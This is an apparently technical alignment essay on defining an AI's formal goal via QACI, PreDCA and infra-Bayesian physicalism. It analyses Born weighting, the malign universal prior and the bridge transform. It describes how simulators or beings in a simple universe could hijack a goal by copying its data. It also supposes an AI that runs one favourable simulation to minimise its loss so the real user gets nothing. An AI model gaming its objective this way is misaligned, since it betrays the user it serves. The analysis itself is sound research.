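The all-zeros branch now gets 2⁻⁴⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its short description no longer makes up for its tiny measure. A chance match of 1,000 bits gets at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁰ times the laptop's weight. QACI already weights branches this way. However, the designers have to specify the Born rule explicitly, so description length no longer explains it.

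However, the same shortcut can reappear in the world part. A world with our physics and one extra rule, "at noon, set this register to zero", is also computable. The zeros aren't improbable in that world, so multiplying by Born measure doesn't help. The extra rule needs the register's address and perhaps 40 bits more. In QACI, where each bit divides the weight by four, those 40 bits alone reduce that world's weight to about 10⁻²⁴ of the original's. This is far smaller than 10⁻¹² but still far larger than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

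One could exclude such worlds by writing a single quantum state and a single law into the goal, but whoever writes the goal would have to know the correct fundamental physics. Leake's universal program would not help, because it runs the altered worlds along with the others. A long archive of past observations would not help either, because an altered world can agree with ours on everything until noon. We think the remaining weight is tolerable when it reflects honest doubt about physics. No past evidence can rule out a law that changes tomorrow, and a cautious person would also give such a law a little credence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a weight of 10⁻²⁴ on accidental oddities can hardly affect which action scores highest.

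### Can counting programs explain the Born rule?

Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, argues that program counting makes sense of squared amplitudes. Randall imagines a machine that scans you, destroys the original, and builds three copies in separate closed rooms. Each room has a box, and two of the boxes contain a live cat while the third contains a dead one. You should expect a live cat with probability 2/3. If the two live-cat rooms are identical in every detail, arguably only one distinct observer sees a live cat, yet anyone who repeated the experiment would still find live cats two thirds of the time. The probability therefore depends on the number of copies, not the number of distinct observers. Randall compares the number of copies to amplitude and the number of distinct observers to a branch count.

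It is hard to explain interference by comparing branches to people in separate rooms, because two amplitudes of opposite sign cancel and two people cannot. Counting computing resources doesn't work either, because a branch with a tiny amplitude takes as much work to compute as one with a large amplitude. Randall instead counts the programs that output an experience. Two experiences can both exist even if many more programs produce one than the other. On this view, amplitudes are like coefficients in an optimal lossy compression, which discards detail as a compressed photograph does, and they measure how information content changes from one experience to the next. Randall thinks there are already plenty of proofs of the Born rule and aims instead to give an intuitive interpretation of amplitudes.

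Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, relies on the Gleason–Busch theorem to explain why the weights are squared amplitudes. The theorem concerns weights that add up properly and are noncontextual, meaning that a branch's weight doesn't depend on which other branches are listed with it. Randall offers no new formal proof and argues that noncontextuality is "completely benign" in an algorithmic framework.

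We are less sure, because of what the theorem leaves open. It shows that the weight of an event must have the form

Tr(ρ P)

where P is the projection operator for the event and ρ is some quantum state. It doesn't show that ρ is the state the world is actually in. Take the actual state and mix in 2⁻⁴⁰ parts of the state in which the register reads all zeros. The mixture obeys both conditions, and it still gives the all-zeros branch a weight of about 2⁻⁴⁰. Randall can exclude it by insisting that all weight comes from the actual wavefunction, which fits the realism about the wavefunction that motivates the whole account. But then that requirement does the work. Counting every program that outputs an experience would bring the mixture back, since some programs reach the experience without going through its amplitude.

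### Specifying a person by the simplest model

Long before QACI, in April 2012, Christiano published a goal that uses similar ideas to specify a person from brain-imaging data. According to the discussion under its announcement, *formalizing value extrapolation*, the formula searches by brute force for a model that explains the data, and treats that model as the person. It then gives this hypothetical person a computer with unlimited time and memory. The person can build a pleasant place to work, recruit simulated colleagues and think for as long as necessary. The process finally outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximize.

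One commenter showed that a formula can identify the person without helping the AI to find them. If a cryptographic hash replaces the imaging data, and the formula includes a search that recovers the data from the hash, the formula still defines the same person. But an AI that couldn't reverse the hash couldn't infer from the formula even that the person opposes torture.

Infinitely many models fit any finite set of brain scans, so the search has to prefer simple ones, and the simplest may not be a model of the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described several ways this could go wrong. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of somebody's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, which isolates nothing about that person. A more powerful agent might also be simulating the person. The simplest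 description of the data may then be a program that runs the simulator, which can alter the person's surroundings to control what the person appears to say. An agent that knows somebody will use such a formula has a reason to simulate the person in this way.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expands on the last of these hazards. A very short program can run a simple universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. If intelligent beings evolve there, they may gradually control more of it. The program must also specify an output, such as one cell read at regular intervals. If the beings guess which cell is read, they can write whatever they like to it, including an exact copy of someone else's data followed by their own message.

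They would still have to choose whose data to copy, but this can take fewer bits than finding the real person, because the beings can choose deliberately. Suppose only one branch in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ contains anyone who writes a formal goal. The Born sampler needs 1,000 bits to reach such a branch. Beings who copy only those branches save the 1,000 bits, and the program doesn't have to define "formal goal", because its inhabitants work that out themselves. If everything else about the fake took 900 bits more than the real world and claw, the fake would have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Born sampling would not help against the fake, since the output cell isn't improbable in its own universe.

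*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the universal distribution is uncomputable. Beings inside a program cannot calculate it, or simulate anyone else who does, so it is unclear what it means for them to look for worlds that use it. This is a fair complaint about some statements of the argument. But the beings would not need exact weights, only a good guess about which strings somebody might put into a goal.

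Others have questioned whether this is an attack at all. If the distribution gives most of its weight to simulators, perhaps we should believe that we live in a simulation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* starts from roughly that intuition and partly abandons it after discussions with several researchers. Even if the intuition were correct, it would offer little reassurance about a formal goal. The people who wrote the goal want the AI to follow the laptop's user, and they wouldn't come to share a simulator's wishes just because a sound argument showed that the simulator was the more likely source of the data.

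### Conspicuous copies and the choice of machine

Within an ordinary branch, filling a warehouse with a million copies need not help an attacker. If a claw first locates the warehouse and then a disk inside it, choosing the disk takes about 20 extra bits, much as in QACI. But if the claw uses plain coordinates, and each disk takes as many bits to locate as the laptop does, the million disks together have a million times the laptop's weight.

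Using coordinates also gives large objects more weight. Advocates of UDASSA accept that a simulation on a computer two atoms thick counts for twice as much as the same simulation on a computer one atom thick, because twice as many addresses lead to it. Similarly, an attacker could store the string in memory cells 1,000 times as wide in each direction. A claw could then read the same bits from 10⁹ times as many starting points, which would shorten the directions by about 30 bits. Placing the disk beside an easily described landmark might save more bits. So the rule resists deliberate quantum splitting, provided the claws are Born samplers, but it still gives more weight to copies that are easier to locate.

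All these comparisons depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so description lengths on two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. Finney regards the distribution as natural because switching between two machines therefore changes each weight by at most a constant factor. That factor can be enormous, however. If translating takes 500 bits in each direction, changing the machine could make one location's description 500 bits longer and another's 500 bits shorter, which would change their relative weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

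The choice of machine matters less in prediction, where data keep arriving and eventually outweigh any constant. A long archive gives a formal goal some of the same benefit, because it lowers the weight of worlds that fit it badly. But a simulator that copies the archive perfectly fits it as well as the real world does. No amount of further data then separates the two, so their relative weight still depends on the choice of machine.

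With Born sampling, description length passes the test about vague branch numbers once the authors have named a machine, even if nobody can compute the answer exactly. They could also favour the laptop by choosing a machine with a short built-in code for its location. QACI's shared hint serves a similar purpose. But to build in that code, they would first have to express the location in the language of fundamental physics, which they hoped the search would do for them.

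## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: which computations a quantum world runs

Measuring description length requires a program that translates physics into the bits on a laptop's disk, and attackers can exploit that translation. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework that is meant to avoid the translation. An agent first describes the universe from the outside, then works out where the universe runs the agent's own program. When applied to quantum mechanics, the framework gives each branch a range of probabilities that anyone is there to see it, instead of a fixed weight.

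### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution and averages over it. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of distributions, which lets it express Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty it has no basis for quantifying. It judges a plan by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. If plan A has an expected loss of 0.2 under one distribution and 0.8 under another, while plan B has 0.5 under both, the agent chooses B. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends this rule when all the agent's models may be wrong, or when the environment may react to the agent's policy.

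In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why averaging over the set would not do as well. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but it knows nothing about the odd days. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If a third of them are ones, its hypotheses are all false, and it may fail to learn even the pattern on the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumption about the odd bits. As long as the true distribution is in its set, it does at least as well as its worst case.

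### From physics to computations

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object to agents that describe the world only through their own inputs. The laws of physics aren't written in terms of camera pixels, so such an agent needs "bridge rules" to connect the laws to its inputs, and these rules may be longer than the laws themselves. Describing the world this way also makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black, and the agent may seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever this happens. That hypothesis looks simple because "all pixels black" is a short description of the agent's input, even though describing the same event in terms of physics would take a very long description.

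Kosoy and Appel therefore start from a joint belief about physics and computation. Let Γ (gamma) be a set of possible "computational universes", each a list of what every program outputs. An agent that hasn't run a program may not know which list is right. Let Φ (phi) be the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis Θ (theta) is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is in Γ and x is in Φ.

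The bridge transform turns this into a belief about which computations the world runs. It adds a third item, α, which is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the physical world contains that output and therefore counts as running the program. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions:

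1. The true list y is always in α.
2. Take any function s that replaces each list with another. Keep only the triples where s(y) is in α, replace y with s(y), and drop α. The result must belong to Θ.

The second condition means that swapping the true list for another in α would not make the physics wrong. Removing triples may reduce the total probability to below 1, which the framework allows.

In an example of our own, a program outputs 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. A lamp turns green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The two distributions have 0.3 in common for "green" and 0.1 for "not green", so they overlap by 0.4. Within that overlap, the lamp could behave the same way whatever the program outputs, so the world may not run the program. The world therefore runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6. If the lamp always matched the output, the world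 would certainly run the program.

The highest probability that the world runs a given computation is always 1, because a more detailed look at the physics might reveal the computation, however unlikely it seems. The informative number is therefore the highest probability that the world does *not* run it.

The transform works only for programs whose output is uncertain. A universe always counts as running 2 + 2, because every list in Γ gives the answer 4. It also always counts as running a program that prints the goal's 1,000-bit string, since the formula already contains the string. On our reading, we therefore can't use the transform to find a file by its contents. We can use it to look for the laptop's user if the formula describes the user as a program whose choices aren't known in advance.

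### A quantum agent with a memory tape

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to a toy model. The agent consists of a memory tape and a policy, which fixes its action after each series of observations. At each step it observes the environment, writes the observation and its action on the tape, and acts. The agent and its environment evolve as one quantum system, without collapse.

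The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, every possible measurement of the whole system has the usual Born probabilities. The model puts no constraint on how the results of different measurements are correlated, because quantum mechanics gives no joint distribution for measurements that can't be made together. The bridge transform then determines the histories (series of observations) on which the world runs the agent.

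One might hope that the probability of a history being absent would be 1 minus its Born probability. This is false in general. Suppose the agent measures a fair quantum coin, sees 0 or 1, and then does a or b. If its policy is always to do a, the final state is

0.707 |saw 0, did a⟩ + 0.707 |saw 1, did a⟩

If the world didn't run the agent on "saw 0", the physics could not depend on what the agent would do after seeing 0. Some measurement of the whole system has a result that occurs with probability 2/3 under this policy and probability zero under both policies that do b after 0. Whenever that result occurs, the world must have run the agent on "saw 0". The probability that the world didn't run it is therefore at most 1/3, whereas collapse would give 1/2. The exact probability is lower than 1/3, according to the paper, and it comes to 0.134.

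The same holds for "saw 1". The probability that at least one of the two histories is absent is then at most 0.134 + 0.134 = 0.268, so by our calculation the world runs both copies of the agent with probability at least 73%. The paper describes its result as a form of many-worlds. Unlike in ordinary many-worlds, though, only some branches contain a running agent.

The main theorem applies to any event, where an event is a set of complete histories with a total Born probability p. It gives limits for the highest probability that the event is absent, which the paper calls an "ultraprobability". Following the steps of the proof, we get

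1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ highest probability that the event is absent ≤ 1 − p

The upper limit comes from reading the tape, which shows a history in the event with probability p. The lower limit comes from comparing two policies that differ only in what they do within the event. Their final states share a part with squared length 1 − p, and the remaining parts are orthogonal. The probability of any measurement outcome therefore differs between the two states by at most √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(p(2 − p)). The rest of the probability is overlap, as with the lamp, and within it the world need not run the agent on the event.

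| Born probability of the event | Highest probability that it is absent |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00005 to 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.134 to 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.859 to 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99859 to 0.999999 |

For the one-in-a-million event, √(p(2 − p)) is about 0.0014, so the world is guaranteed to run the agent there only with a probability between 0.000001 and 0.0014.

Under Born weighting, a very unlikely branch always exists and adds a tiny amount to the total. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, such a branch is usually absent but counts in full when it is present. The framework needs no cutoff, unlike a rule that ignores branches below a minimum measure. For decisions based on expected loss, the practical difference from Born weighting may be small, because a 0.0014 probability of counting in full has much the same effect as a weight of 0.0014. The larger difference is that the probability of a branch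 being present can be far above its Born measure.

The gap may exist partly because the model is so small. The paper says, without proof, that exact agreement with collapse seems to return in the limit of many possible actions, and that there might no longer be several copies in that limit.

### Unfinished histories and long-run losses

Suppose a history ends at noon and can continue in several ways. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the probability of the noon history equals the total probability of its continuations. In the toy model, the probability that the noon history is absent can be lower than the probability that all its continuations are absent. The world may therefore run the agent up to noon without running it on any complete continuation, which the paper loosely describes as branches "disappearing". The limits in the theorem still hold for unfinished histories.

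A formal goal would have to specify whether it refers to an unfinished history, such as "the user has just read the file", or a longer one, such as "the user read the file, typed a message and went home". The choice would make no difference under Born weighting, but it can under infra-Bayesian physicalism.

In the paper's framework, any policy's expected loss is at most its expected loss under collapse. For the fair coin, suppose seeing 0 gives a loss of 0 and seeing 1 gives a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.5 under collapse but 0.134 in the framework, because one copy that sees 0 is enough to bring the loss down to zero.

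Over many steps, the difference can become unimportant. An environment is "communicating" if some policy can get from any state to any other with non-zero probability. The paper proves that in such an environment, the lowest achievable total losses under the two theories differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. A policy that is best under one theory is then nearly best, per step, under the other. The proof assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the environment.

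The theorem doesn't help when everything depends on one early result. If the first measurement puts the agent permanently in a good or a bad state, the two theories can disagree by an amount proportional to the total time. A formal goal that refers to one file and one message looks more like this case, since the events at noon can't be repeated.

By our calculation, a quantum gamble with a 1% chance of no loss and a 99% chance of a loss of 1 can have an expected loss of only 0.859 in the two-action model, whereas the Born rule gives 0.99. An agent using the lower figure would prefer the gamble to a certain loss of 0.9.

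Following the framework can also lead to a different choice than assuming collapse in a single experiment. In Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend's loss depends on Wigner's result, a friend who believes that the first measurement collapsed the state may choose a different policy from one who expects the laboratory to stay in superposition. In the paper's version, a friend who follows the framework chooses the policy suited to superposition.

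### Whether duplicates count once

The bridge transform produces a set of facts about computations. Running the same program on the same input a second time adds no new fact, so exact duplicates count once. A million identical simulations of the laptop's user have the same effect on α as one.

Copies that have seen different things count separately, because the program had different inputs. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel use the loss of the best-off copy instead of adding up the losses of all the copies. If one copy has a loss of 0.2 and a million others have 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.2.

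Leake argues from quantum amplitude that duplicates should count more than once. When a branch splits, it divides a fixed amount of "reality fluid" among the new branches, and an experience with more of this fluid matters more. If repeating an experience added nothing, it is hard to see why giving it more amplitude should add anything either. Then there would be no point in making a good outcome more likely in a universe where it already happens in some branch. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* similarly argues that many-worlds is hard to reconcile with an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter.

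Kosoy's framework offers a reply to Leake's argument, because amplitude affects whether the world runs the experience at all. If the experience has a Born probability of 0.999, it is guaranteed to exist with a probability of at least 0.999. At 0.001, the guaranteed probability is at most about 0.045. Someone can therefore count duplicates once and still have a reason to make good outcomes more likely. This reply depends on some branches being absent, so we think Leake's argument still works against anyone who believes that every branch exists and counts duplicates once.

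### Finding the user through the AI

Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which inspired part of QACI, uses the bridge transform to find the person an AI should help. The AI first works out which programs the world runs, and then which of them behave like agents with goals.

To do this, it compares a program's policy with random policies. If only one random policy in 1,024 would achieve a given goal at least as well, the program scores 10 bits of intelligence for that goal, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A high score for a simple goal is evidence that the program has that goal. Simplicity matters because otherwise one could credit a rock with the goal of doing exactly what rocks do.

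Next, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. These include the user who launched it, but also the user's parents and anyone who might be simulating the scene. A classification step has to select the user from these, for instance by how closely each one interacts with the AI. The AI then tries to achieve the goals of whichever agent it has selected.

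Unlike a string of bits, this approach excludes a stray disk with the right contents, because the disk is not an agent, and an alien who copies the string, because the alien played no part in creating the AI. The precursor test resembles our earlier suggestion of changing the string at a candidate location and checking whether the AI's goal file changes, but it identifies a person instead of a file.

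Simulators are the main danger, as they are for description length. Someone who simulates the AI and its user is a precursor of the simulated AI, and might make their own connection to it look closer than the user's. Kosoy replies that the simulation has to match everything the AI can see, including how the user and the AI respond to each other, so the attacker can't weaken the user's connection to the AI without revealing the simulation. This seems right about the user's connection, but it doesn't show that the classification will always exclude the simulator. Kosoy also lists possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among the main concerns about the proposal.

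Kosoy and Appel expect simulators to have less of an advantage under physicalism than under ordinary simplicity weighting. An attacker can often give a simulated AI much simpler bridge rules than the real world would need. A physicalist agent needs no bridge rules, so the real world no longer loses weight for requiring complex ones. They think such attacks remain possible but would not make false worlds overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

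### More computation is never worse

The framework requires that running additional computations never increases the loss, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. This follows because a closer look at physics can always reveal more computation, so a worst-case agent can't rely on any computation being absent. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and creating another copy of itself never increases the loss.

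Most people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and whole worlds that are worse than nothing. An AI that obeyed the principle would prefer a future of endless suffering to an empty one. Kosoy and Appel suggest that it would rarely face this choice unless something had already gone badly wrong. They also consider that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be mistaken, or that we should accept the principle. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework and says that every known solution requires "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

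A version without the principle followed in 2025. Kosoy, who now calls the framework Formal Computational Realism, considers the quantum result a milestone but says someone still needs to check whether it holds for the 2025 version.

The toy model also separates the agent from its environment by hand, although the framework is supposed to make this unnecessary. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that allowing every function s in the definition of the bridge transform doesn't feel fully principled. One critic of the paper doubts that an account of the world based only on information can explain conscious experience. That may matter for ethics, but a formal goal can refer to a computation even if we don't know whether that computation is conscious.

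A more relevant worry for goals is that there may be no objective fact about which computations the world runs. If the AI's hypothesis already includes a program's output, the transform counts that output as physically present. Kosoy and Appel answer that an AI is part of the physical world, so when it learns a fact, the world does contain that fact. But then an AI could change what counts as real by calculating something. Suppose a goal rewards histories in which the user's wish comes true. On our reading, the AI could run one detailed simulation in which the wish comes true, and the rule about the best-off copy would let that simulation determine the whole loss, so the user on Earth would get nothing.

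This makes the third test, about gaining weight by splitting or copying, the hardest for the framework. A single copy with a different and better history can outweigh everything else. However, an attacker gains nothing from a million exact duplicates, and splitting a branch can't raise its guaranteed probability above √(p(2 − p)).

The framework works better with longer patterns. Suppose noise writes the string in an unrelated machine, and an agent's history includes reading it there. With 1,000 random bits, that history has a Born probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Its guaranteed probability of existing is then at most about √2 · 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Each extra bit halves the Born probability but divides this limit by only √2, so the same protection may require twice as many bits.

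Later splitting can change the probability of absence, as the noon history shows, but only within the theorem's limits. If a laboratory splits one "no" branch into 1,024, their total Born probability stays the same, and so do the limits. For a message with a Born probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.134 and 0.5.

The toy model uses every possible measurement and never divides the state into branches, so it doesn't need a definite number of branches. Using this approach would, however, require writing down the program the AI is meant to find. For PreDCA, that program is the AI's own code, which is available. A goal that starts from a particular person would require a description of that person as a program, which nobody yet knows how to write.
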